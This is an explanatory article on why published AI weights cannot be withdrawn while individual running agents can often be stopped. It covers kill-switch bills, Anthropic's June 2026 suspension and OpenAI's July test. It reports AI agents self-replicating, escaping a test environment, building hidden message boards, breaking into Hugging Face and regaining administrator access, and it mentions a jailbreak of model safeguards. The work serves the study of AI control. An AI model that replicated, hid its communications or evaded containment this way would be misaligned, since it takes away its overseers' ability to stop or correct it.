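# Revoking an AI model versus stopping its running instances

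## Weights, running copies and the claim that no one can shut an AI off

Revoking an AI model, or withdrawing it, means ending everyone's ability to run it. Stopping an instance means halting one running copy of the model and keeping it from resuming. Talk of an AI "off switch" tends to cover both, but revoking a model involves dealing with a file that may be stored on thousands of disks in dozens of countries, while stopping an instance involves dealing with a process on a machine that somebody owns, powers and pays for.

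The difference matters most for models that their developers have released for anyone to download. Nobody can withdraw those models, but whether anybody can stop the agents running on them is a separate question. People who say that "no one can shut it off" often overlook this distinction.

### What is running when an AI is running

A language model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples until they yield useful output, and the trained weights determine what the model produces for a given input. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

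The file produces no output until someone loads it into the memory of suitable chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and runs software that passes an input through the weights and returns the result. This process, called inference, takes far less hardware than training. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. A small firm can therefore rent enough hardware to run a model that very few organisations can build.

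Inference alone only turns text into more text. Software called a harness, or scaffolding, turns the model into an agent. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. When the model's output contains a command, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text so far and passes everything back to the model, which produces the next command. The loop runs until the task is finished or something interrupts it. Because the weights do not change while the agent works, the harness also has to store any notes the agent will need later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent by its ability to make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

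An instance is one such agent at work. It consists of weights loaded on particular hardware, along with a harness, a memory and whatever passwords and keys it has. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Palisade Research, describes a full copy of an agent as consisting of the weights, the inference software, the harness and the prompt that sets the task. One set of weights can support any number of instances at once. OpenAI had some 1,200 agents running in a single internal test in July 2026, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems. Halting one of them would have left the others running and the weights untouched.

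An instance's operator is the person or organisation that launches it or keeps it running. When a model has been downloaded, the developer often doesn't know who the operator is.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs only on machines its provider controls. Customers send requests and receive answers over the internet, but the weights never leave those machines, so the provider keeps a good deal of control over access. Anthropic's Claude models work this way. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls AI companies have while their models are in use, reports from the companies' own documentation that Anthropic can slow, suspend or end a customer's access and that OpenAI retires whole models after giving notice. Providers can also act fast. Perez recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all users after the US government ordered it to bar foreign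 nationals from using them.

An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone may download and run. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models no outsider can use, through access by app or by code, to weights published together with training data. The important point on this scale for shutting a model off is where the weights become downloadable. After that, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA explains, users can run the model on their own or rented machines, and the developer can neither see what they do with it nor withdraw their access.

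The two kinds of model also differ in where an agent physically runs. With a hosted model, the agent's harness usually runs on the customer's computer, while the weights run at the provider. This can make "escape" a misleading word. During the July 2026 test, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, reached the open internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main download site for AI models. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. Each action the agents took on Hugging Face's network was therefore still computed by OpenAI's machines.

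Everything needed to run an open-weight model can be on one machine. Air and colleagues write that a finished copy of such a model has no external dependencies, which is right in the sense that no outside company has to serve the model. The copy still uses somebody's GPUs and electricity.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that the most capable open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If that gap holds, open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, will be able to do by the end of the year what only closed models can do this spring.

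### What a running instance needs

Every instance needs hardware and electricity. Most need a network connection as well, and many need accounts and money.

- **Hardware** means chips with enough memory to hold the weights, and disk space to store them. One of the models that Air and colleagues tested, Qwen3.6-27B, runs on a single A100, a data-centre GPU that rents for $1–2 an hour. A larger one, with weights of about 119 gigabytes, needs two of the more powerful H100s, at $5–8 an hour. Only a small share of the servers reachable from the internet have GPUs of this class.
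- **Electricity** keeps the weights in the GPU's memory. A power cut clears them from there but leaves the file on the disk, so the instance can come back if someone, or some start-up script, launches it again.
- **A network connection** is not necessary for inference. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count offline use among the benefits of open weights. But an agent that sends email, trades or touches other computers cannot do its work without a connection, and an agent built on a hosted model needs one at every step.
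- **Accounts** let an agent in where strangers may not go: a mailbox, a cloud service, a payment system. Getting them can be hard. Reviewing evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that stand between an applicant and rented computing power. Losing accounts can be crippling too, and there is already a product built on that fact. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent relies on, as described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).
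- **Money** pays for rented hardware, for hosted models and for power. Usually the operator pays. If the agent is running on a hacked server, the server's owner pays without knowing it.

An agent doing a task that involves no one else, on a private machine, needs very little from this list, while one that runs a business from a rented server needs all of it.

### The worry, set out as an argument

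The 2026 version of this worry comes from the Palisade study, in which models broke into deliberately vulnerable machines and set up working copies there. Air and colleagues write that once an agent leaves the infrastructure it started on and begins to replicate, "there is no single off switch". They describe the result as a growing population of agents on scattered hardware, which no one owns and no one can easily shut down. This is weaker than the claim that no one can shut an AI off, because "easily" leaves open that a shutdown is possible but difficult.

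Axios reported in September 2026 that "there's no single plug to pull" because a powerful AI system runs across many computers at once. A company could still turn off individual servers. Palisade makes a similar claim for a different reason, which is that there may be many complete copies, each able to keep running without the others.

For open-weight models, the reasoning behind the blunt version goes roughly like this:

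1. Anyone can obtain and keep the weights.
2. So nobody can withdraw the model.
3. So nobody can stop the agents that run on it.

The first line is true of any open-weight model by definition. The second follows from it, since a developer has no way to reach files on other people's disks. The trouble comes at the third. Line (2) is about a file, and about what people anywhere remain able to do with it. Line (3) is about machines that are switched on now. That everyone could start an agent tomorrow does not tell us whether anyone can halt the one running today. To get from (2) to (3), the argument needs help from two further premises:

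4. Running copies lie beyond the reach of whoever controls their hardware, network, accounts and money.
5. New copies start faster than old ones are stopped.

(4) and (5) support different readings of (3). If (3) means that nobody can halt a given agent, it depends on (4). If it means that nobody can reduce the number of agents running, even though each one can be halted, it depends on (5). For example, if defenders stop twenty agents a day and thirty new ones start, every stop has worked and the total still rises. Someone who believes (3) should therefore be able to say which reading they mean. A person worried about hidden hardware will want to know where GPUs are, while a person worried about pace will care more about how quickly anyone notices a new copy.

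People do hold both premises. Barnett comes close to (4). He argues that containing a dangerous model once it exists would mean consolidating and monitoring even small clusters of chips that could run it, which may prove prohibitively difficult. His list of ways to lose control also has separate entries for the release of a dangerous model and the release of autonomous models, two events that the blunt version treats as one. He marks both as almost impossible to reverse. Air and colleagues assert something like (5). A replication took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests, and they say this produces copies faster than human responders can find and neutralise them.

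There are also reasons for doubt. NTIA observes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. This counts against (4) for those models, because a data centre has an owner who can be found. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. One of the two organisations behind their framework, Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself, and a lack of evidence is weak reassurance about agents that have only recently become capable. Still, accepting (2), as Tse and colleagues do without reservation, does not commit anyone to (3).

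### One agent on a rented server

Suppose a man downloads Qwen3.6-27B from Hugging Face. He rents a server with one A100 from a cloud company, copies the weights onto it, and installs inference software and an agent harness. He then gives the agent the password to a mailbox so it can answer customers of a ticket-resale business that has no tickets.

After complaints, Hugging Face deletes the model's page, but the agent keeps running. Its harness sends each request to the inference software on the same server, and neither needs to contact Hugging Face again. The agent would keep working even after a restart, because the weights are on the server's own disk.

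In the reverse case, Hugging Face leaves the page up and the cloud company ends the rental. The agent stops, perhaps halfway through an email, and the company wipes the disk and rents the server to someone else. People continue to download the same weights from Hugging Face.

In this second version, (1) and (2) are true throughout, but the agent still stops, so (3) does not follow from (2) alone.

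The story can easily be changed to include the missing premises. If the server were in the man's cellar, there would be no rental for a cloud company to end. Someone would have to find the machine and then go through his electricity supplier, his internet provider or the police. If nobody could do even that, (4) would be true of this agent. Alternatively, the server could stay in the data centre, but the man could keep a spare copy of the weights on his laptop and rent from a competitor the same afternoon the first company closes his account. One man doing this once would only inconvenience two cloud companies. For (5) to hold, enough people would have to do it, or enough agents would have to do it for themselves, to outpace everyone who is closing accounts.

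## Withdrawing a model, and why published weights cannot be withdrawn

A company that announces it has withdrawn a model may have done any of several things, most of which leave people able to run it.

| Act | Who can do it | What it ends | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring a hosted model | The provider | Customers' access | The provider's own weights, ready to go back into service |
| Delisting a download | The publisher or the download site | New downloads from that page | Every copy people have already made |
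| Ending a licence | Whoever holds the rights | Permission to use the weights | The ability to run them |
| Deleting the developer's copies | The developer | The developer's ability to run or restore the model | Copies that anyone else holds, including stolen ones |
| Proving that every copy is gone | Nobody, at present | Other people's doubt | No copies, if the proof is sound |

Licences are the weakest way to stop a model from running. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI published in December 2023, came with the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright grant is expressly irrevocable. If Mistral stopped offering the model, anyone with a copy could lawfully keep using it. Meta's licences for its Llama models are stricter. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the files. Meta can sue a known company that doesn't comply, but a user it can't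 identify can keep running the model without permission.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Retiring a hosted model, by contrast, can take effect within hours. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

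At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* states that the directive did not order a general public shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

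The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic called the finding minor and objected to the recall, but complied.

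Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and the next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 was off for about nineteen days, longer than the two weeks given in the title of Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

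The suspension could cover everyone because all access ran through Anthropic or the cloud companies that offer its models. It was easy to reverse because Anthropic still had the weights.

Anthropic also tried other models on the flaws in the Amazon report. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Anthropic had an interest in that result, since it was arguing that the directive was unwarranted. If the result is right, the ability that prompted the directive was also available in a model that no directive could have withdrawn.

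### A bill to require an off switch

Anthropic already had the means to comply. A bill now before Congress would require the largest providers to have such means. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules for the companies covered. Each company would have to be able to stop inference on a model, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department could order any of these steps after a serious incident, such as a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage.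 Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

A company under such an order would also have to preserve the model's weights, so the "kill switch" in the title is a power to take a hosted model out of service without deleting it.

Most open-weight models fall outside the bill because of how it defines a covered company, though no clause exempts them by name. The company must operate the system and offer it to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. It must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, and the computing used to develop the system must have cost more than $100 million. A developer that only posts the weights for download doesn't meet this definition.

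In an August interview reproduced in his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu confirmed that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change a model however they like once it is on the internet. He did not rule out including them in an "alert system" later.

In *AI #179 Part 2*, the newsletter writer thezvi reads the bill the same way and says supporters of open models worry that a later change of definition could bring those models under the bill, leaving their developers unable to comply. The text would allow such a change, because the department would have to update its definitions every year and consider, among other factors, how developers make their weights available.

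A company that published a model's weights and also earned $500 million by running the model for customers would seem to meet the definition. It could shut down its own service on request, but it could not "stop inference" on copies that other people hold. The department would presumably have to limit the duty to the hosted service.

Another July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's own development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The summary does not mention copies held by others.

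Neither bill is law. In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The bill might not have covered the OpenAI breach that gave it momentum, because its definition of an incident excludes structured testing and, according to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

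### Why published weights stay available

The first reason for Lieu's difficulty is that a downloaded copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, bit for bit. Download sites usually publish a checksum for each file, a short string computed from its contents. If a user's copy produces the same string, the user can be confident that it is complete and unaltered. The copy then works without the original and doesn't wear out with use.

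The copies then multiply without the developer's help. Companies that rely on a model store it on their own servers so they don't have to download it again. Other sites mirror popular models. Hobbyists post compressed versions that fit on smaller machines and versions retrained for particular jobs. These modified versions have new names and checksums, so a search for the original file will miss them.

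In April 2024, a group of Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later, explaining that they had missed a toxicity test that their release process required. People who had already downloaded the model uploaded it again, some of them to Hugging Face, the site the researchers had just removed it from.

Hugging Face could in principle find and delete re-uploads on its own site. That isn't possible with peer-to-peer sharing, because no single site holds the file. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B this way on 8 December 2023, when it posted a magnet link on X. A magnet link identifies a file by a checksum, whereas an ordinary web link points to the place that stores it. The user's file-sharing program uses the checksum to find other computers that have the file. It downloads pieces from many of them at once, checks each piece, and begins offering those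 pieces to other users. The download keeps working as long as the people online have a complete set of pieces between them. Once enough people had the file, Mistral could have closed its website and its X account without interrupting anyone's download.

The size of published weights is not much of an obstacle to copying them. Mixtral's came to about 90 gigabytes, which takes two hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Barnett puts the top open models at a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours on the same connection and a little over two hours at a gigabit per second.

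### A few holders, or thousands

Withdrawing a published model would require deleting every copy, because any remaining copy could be duplicated and distributed again. Suppose 1,000 people have the weights, and each independently has a 99% chance of obeying an order to delete them. The chance that all of them obey is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, and on average ten copies would remain. With only five holders, the chance that all of them obey is about 95%.

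Even these figures overstate how well the order would work, because the people with the strongest reasons to keep a dangerous model are the least likely to delete it.

Barnett draws a similar distinction. He writes that if a developer has shared weights with a limited group, authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, though it would be extremely difficult to verify that no one had made another copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model small enough to run on unmonitored hardware, preventing its use could become effectively impossible.

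A small group can also become a large one quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum as a peer-to-peer download.

Barnett argues that verifiable deletion is unsolved even for a model that has never left its developer. Developers train a frontier model on many chips at once, with many instances of the weights spread across the hardware. They also save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout the run, so many copies exist in many places by the time training ends.

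Tamper-proof records of the whole process would help, but they would not be enough. Barnett points out that someone might still extract the weights through a side channel, meaning physical traces of a chip's activity such as its power use. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider because it has the chips. Monitoring the developer once the danger is known may also come too late, because a copy could already have been taken.

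Barnett is mainly concerned with rival governments that want assurance about one another's models. A company may well succeed in wiping every copy it has, but it would have trouble showing this to someone who doesn't trust it. Proving that no copy exists would require searching everywhere one could be.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach is an example on a smaller scale. According to a reporter's notes that thezvi reproduces, chief executive Sam Altman told journalists at the Capitol that the rogue model had been permanently deactivated. A deactivated model may still be stored on a disk, and the journalists would have had no way to check a claim that it had been deleted.

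### What delisting still does

Delisting a model reduces how many new people get it. Most users download from the most obvious source, and much inference software can fetch a model from Hugging Face by name. Once the page is removed, the usual command fails. This also affects software agents, such as those in the Palisade experiments, which fetched their weights from Hugging Face.

A determined user will look for a mirror and probably find one. A stranger's copy could contain changes, though, and a user who never saved the original checksum has no easy way to detect them. Finding and checking a copy might take a competent person an afternoon, which may be enough to put off someone who was only curious.

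Delisting probably has a larger effect on companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. These companies have good legal and reputational reasons to drop a model that its publisher has disowned. Many users rely on them instead of downloading the weights because they don't own suitable GPUs. For a terabyte-sized model, which most people could not run on their own hardware, losing these services could matter more than losing the download page.

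A publisher that abandons a model usually stops releasing improved or corrected versions, and newer models soon make the old one less attractive. But the old weights still work as well as they did before, including for any harmful task the model could already perform.

All of these effects depend heavily on timing. A publisher that removes a file within an hour may leave only a handful of copies, and could conceivably contact everyone who has one. Once the file has been on a popular site for a year, removing it mainly affects people who haven't downloaded it yet. A court order to take down the page would have the same limits as voluntary removal.

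### Weights that need permission to run

Some researchers have proposed publishing weights in a form that the developer could later disable. The best-known scheme is OML, short for "open, monetizable and loyal", which Cheng, Contente and colleagues described in a 2024 white paper. Anyone could download an OML model and run it on their own machine, but it would give useful answers only when each input came with an authorisation from the model's owner. If the owner stopped issuing authorisations, every copy would become useless at once, and the model would be fully withdrawn.

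The obstacle to withdrawing published weights is that the person with the file also controls the machine it runs on. The machine has to carry out the real computation to produce a good answer, and its owner can watch that computation, save the results and edit the software.

The simplest lock is a check in the surrounding program that stops the model from running without valid authorisation. A skilled user can find the check and remove it, as people have long done with paid software. The developer can disguise the code to make this slower, but the user has no deadline and can try as often as they like.

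A developer could instead train the lock into the weights, leaving no separate check to remove. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built similar models to study whether tests can uncover hidden abilities (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024). Their models performed well when the prompt contained a password and imitated a weaker model when it did not. Further training on a few high-quality examples was often enough to restore the full ability without the password, and anyone who holds open weights can do such training. A lock designed to resist retraining might last longer, but it would have to withstand every method that any holder tried.

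Fully homomorphic encryption offers stronger protection in theory. It lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so the user could run the model but would still need the owner's key to read the answer. The method is far too slow for ordinary use with large language models.

Secure hardware is more practical. Some processors, including recent data-centre GPUs, have a protected area meant to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. A developer could publish encrypted weights and release the key only to such chips, then withhold it when the developer wanted the model to stop. This could work against most users, at least until someone broke the chip's protection, perhaps through the side-channel attacks that worry Barnett. But users could no longer read the weights or alter them freely, which is much of what people want from an open-weight model, so the arrangement is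 closer to a hosted model that runs in the customer's building.

The first practical version of OML uses a more modest method called fingerprinting. The developer trains the model to give specific, odd replies to secret questions. If the developer later suspects that a company is selling the model without permission, it can ask the company's service those questions and check for the replies. A match is evidence for a lawsuit or a financial penalty. Fingerprinting doesn't stop the model from running, and it doesn't help when an agent runs on a private machine where the developer can't question it.

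One person can also defeat any of these locks for everyone, as with delisting. If someone strips the protection and posts the result, everyone else can download a file with no lock. A lock also has to be in place before publication, so none of these schemes could work on weights that people have already downloaded.

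## What counts as stopping a running agent

Nobody can take published weights back, so for an open-weight model the practical question is whether anyone can stop the agents running on it. Someone who reports that an agent "has stopped" could mean that a process has ended, that the agent's work has ended, that its operator can no longer start it, or that no copies are running anywhere. Each of the first three can be true while the next one is false.

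### From one process to a whole population

A process is a running program. An open-weight agent usually has at least two, one for the inference software and one for the harness. Whoever administers the machine can end both within seconds and confirm it by checking the list of running processes. The processes may start again, though, because administrators commonly set important programs to restart after a crash, and the restart software often treats a deliberate kill as a crash.

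An agent consists of its process plus the memory, credentials and goals that make the next run a continuation of the last one. For the ticket reseller's agent described earlier, these are its notes on customers, the mailbox password and the prompt that sets its task. The agent has stopped when no process anywhere is carrying on that work with that memory and those credentials. The agent can stop without anyone ending its process. For example, if the email company changes the password, the process may run for days without answering any customers.

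An operator who has kept the notes and the password can start the agent again. Stopping the operator means leaving him unable or unwilling to relaunch it, perhaps because the police have his equipment or a fine has made the business pointless. If the operator is honest and didn't know what the agent was doing, a phone call may be enough. Some agents have no operator, such as those that another agent has set up on a hacked server.

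To stop a population of agents, someone first has to decide which copies belong to it. The target might be every agent running the same ticket fraud, or every copy descended from one agent. Hardly anyone would want to stop every agent that runs on Qwen3.6-27B, since most of them presumably do ordinary work. Stopping the chosen population means bringing the number of running copies to zero and keeping it there, which depends partly on how fast new copies start.

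Ending processes one at a time can fail even when a single command would end them all. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested 21 models as agents on a cluster of machines managed by Kubernetes, a program that keeps a chosen number of copies of a service running. In one test, the agents had to keep a service fast as demand rose. They could do this by raising the number of copies of themselves, but nobody told them to. Over ten trials, Claude Sonnet 4 created 20 copies and never exceeded what the task needed, while Qwen2.5-72B created 66 and exceeded it every time.

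If an engineer killed one of those surplus copies, Kubernetes would start a replacement, because the chosen number of copies would not have changed. Setting that number to zero would end them all. Zhang and colleagues report that more than half the models showed a marked tendency to uncontrolled replication under pressure. In this test, though, the copies stayed inside one cluster with one owner, who could easily remove them if he or she knew about them.

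### Four hard cases

Suppose the cloud company pauses the ticket reseller's server instead of wiping it. Rented servers are often virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software that share a physical computer. The company can save a virtual machine's state to a file called a snapshot. If the snapshot includes the machine's memory and someone later resumes it, the harness can continue where it left off, though the inference software may have to reload the weights first.

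The process has stopped, but the agent is only dormant. Whether it stays dormant depends on who has the snapshot. A cloud company that keeps the snapshot as evidence and never resumes it has stopped the agent for practical purposes. If the reseller can download the snapshot, he can resume the agent on another machine. A long pause may also make it harder for the agent to pick up where it left off, because passwords expire and customers go elsewhere.

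**An agent restored from its notes.** Now suppose the company does wipe the server, but the harness has been copying the agent's notes to a storage account every night. The reseller rents another machine, downloads Qwen again and loads last night's copy. The old process is gone, and the new one runs on different hardware. Yet the agent still has the mailbox password and a record of what it promised each customer. At worst, it has lost a day of notes and answers some emails twice.

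The cloud company has ended the original instance and its use of that server, but it has not stopped the agent. It couldn't have done so alone, because other companies held the notes and the mailbox. The reseller could also load the notes on two machines. There would then be equal reason to call each copy the old agent, and stopping one would not affect the other.

The reseller could instead keep the notes, the mailbox and the server, and set the harness to call a different model. Even if it were possible to withdraw Qwen, he could get around the withdrawal this way. Businesses whose agents ran on a hosted model had a similar option in June, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 but left its other models available.

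Here Qwen's part in the fraud has ended, but the fraud continues if the new model cooperates. The prompt states the task, but how a model responds depends on its training, and a different model might refuse to sell tickets that don't exist. The fraud would then stop even though the process, memory and accounts were all intact.

**A hosted model in charge of open-weight ones.** *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article, begins with a story set in 2030. A man lets Claude improve his home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7, and sends out small Qwen agents to examine his router and nearby access points. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. The Qwen agents shut down long ago, and no one admits to running the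 copy of Claude that approved the change.

If the agents were still running when the FBI arrived, Anthropic could cut off the man's account and end all the Claude copies that depended on it. The Qwen agents would keep running. Those waiting for instructions would be idle, while those with a standing task would continue until they finished it. Their harness might also let them take instructions from another model. Shutting down only the Qwen agents would work until Claude started more. Someone would have to cut off the account, shut down the Qwen agents and then restore the router, since the network went on using the neighbours' connections long after the Qwen agents had gone.

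### How many agents there are

Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors their story contains. The original Claude and its seventeen copies could count as one actor because they have the same weights, or as eighteen because each has its own task and memory. Which count is useful depends on what someone wants to stop. A developer deciding which models to retire would count by weights, while an engineer ending a list of processes would count instances.

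The count also depends on what is being counted in OpenAI's July 2026 test, which involved two models behind the break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents and one operator. Counting by shared purpose is even harder. Some agents described themselves as a "swarm", and when one asked the others to wait while it prepared its next step, they did. But another complained that a group of agents had ignored its requests to pause.

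Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI systems. "Thin" identity links each AI action to a responsible human, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that caused the harm. They argue that thin identity isn't enough, because owners often can't foresee or watch what their agents do. A legal system with only thin identity would be like one that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's killing spree but couldn't punish the employee.

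The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom they cite as an opponent, holds that the law's main task is to divide rights and duties among human beings. His approach handles much of the problem of stopping an agent. A court that knows who the operator is can order him to shut everything down without deciding whether eighteen copies of Claude are one agent. Thick identity matters more when the operator is dead, abroad or unaware of the agent. It also matters when a court has ordered an agent to stop and the operator claims that the agent he restored from its notes, or moved to another model, is a new one.

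The article's solution is a new kind of company, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An action on its behalf would have legal effect only if it carried a digital certificate unique to that A-corp. The owner would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs.

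A court would then have a named owner to summon and assets to seize. It could presumably also suspend the certificate, which would stop the agents from signing contracts or spending the company's money. None of this depends on which weights the agents use or where they run, so an order against the A-corp would still apply after a restoration or a change of model. If Claude had given the Qwen agents permission to act for the A-corp, the order would apply to them too.

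The thick half of the scheme depends on the prediction that surviving A-corps will come to behave like single agents that avoid fines. Agents need resources, above all computing power, to achieve anything, so Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs that run an A-corp to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. They also expect badly organised A-corps to run out of money. The prediction is plausible if A-corps compete and courts collect the fines, but no one has tried the scheme. The scheme also lets agents own the money and computing power that keep them running. The article treats this as leverage because a court can take away whatever an A-corp owns. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime.

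A reseller who sells tickets he doesn't have is unlikely to register his agent. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough and propose legal mandates, enforced by restricting access to things such as US markets and computing power. If cloud companies had to turn away any agent without a certificate, the reseller would have trouble renting a server, but the rule would do little to stop him from running the agent on his own computer.

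### The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face

OpenAI was running the test in the July incident and owned the weights, machines and network involved, so these agents should have been as easy to stop as any. OpenAI stopped them within about a day of the alert that led to their discovery, but it had not stopped them after earlier alerts.

The test, called ExploitGym, measured how well models could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on those tasks began using a shared software service as a message board to trade notes. They also began looking for answers outside the test, and guessed that Hugging Face might have some.

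The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What people did | What they left running or able to run |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and advised that they need not stop the test | The test |
| 5 July | OpenAI took the shared service offline after an outage and revoked the agents' credentials | The model, which returned to testing on 7 July |
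| By 16 July | Hugging Face removed the intruders from its systems | The agents, on OpenAI's machines |
| 20 July | OpenAI stopped the test and blocked it from restarting | Other work using the same family of models |
| 23 July | OpenAI reported that all work on that family had ended and locked the weights | At least one saved version that staff had missed |
| 25 July | OpenAI halted all training and inference for the main model and those derived from it | The missed version |
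| 29 July | OpenAI found and shut down the missed version | Nothing known, though OpenAI kept the weights |

The measures of 5 July appeared to have stopped the agents. They also wiped the message board, although the responders didn't yet understand its importance. By 8 July, agents in the resumed tests had built another. OpenAI notes that these agents' model had been in training while the earlier board existed. If the model learned during training to look for such channels, the habit would have been in its weights, so deleting the messages would not have removed it and every new instance would start with it.

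Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently, through a system that uses language models to pick out real threats from its security data (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Staff closed the route the intruders had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They did this without knowing whose agents these were, or whether the agents ran on a hosted or an open-weight model.

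Hugging Face could cut off the agents' access to its own systems, but it couldn't stop them from running. They kept running at OpenAI, where they turned to the company's internal network. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, it did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

Two days later an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the shared service. Investigators traced it to the test, and on 20 July they found evidence linking it to Hugging Face. Stopping the test ended its agents without anyone having to identify them one by one. The cleanup took more work. Among other things, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected cluster.

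They had good reason to be thorough. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. These agents had their own tasks and were not restored copies of the earlier ones. Ending the earlier agents would not have been enough, because the access they had obtained outlasted them.

The stop on 20 July came 12 days after the agents regained internet access and 23 days after the June alert. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and other cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board or its significance. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. The OpenAI case supports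 her, though people saw several of the signs and didn't recognise what they meant.

Even after 20 July, OpenAI needed nine more days to find the last known version of the model in use, although it had full legal and technical access to its own systems. A regulator trying to list the copies of an open-weight model would have far less access.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in an update to its first statement that it had encrypted the deactivated research model and restricted access to it. Like a cloud company that keeps a snapshot, OpenAI could restart the model, so the model stays stopped only as long as OpenAI chooses not to.

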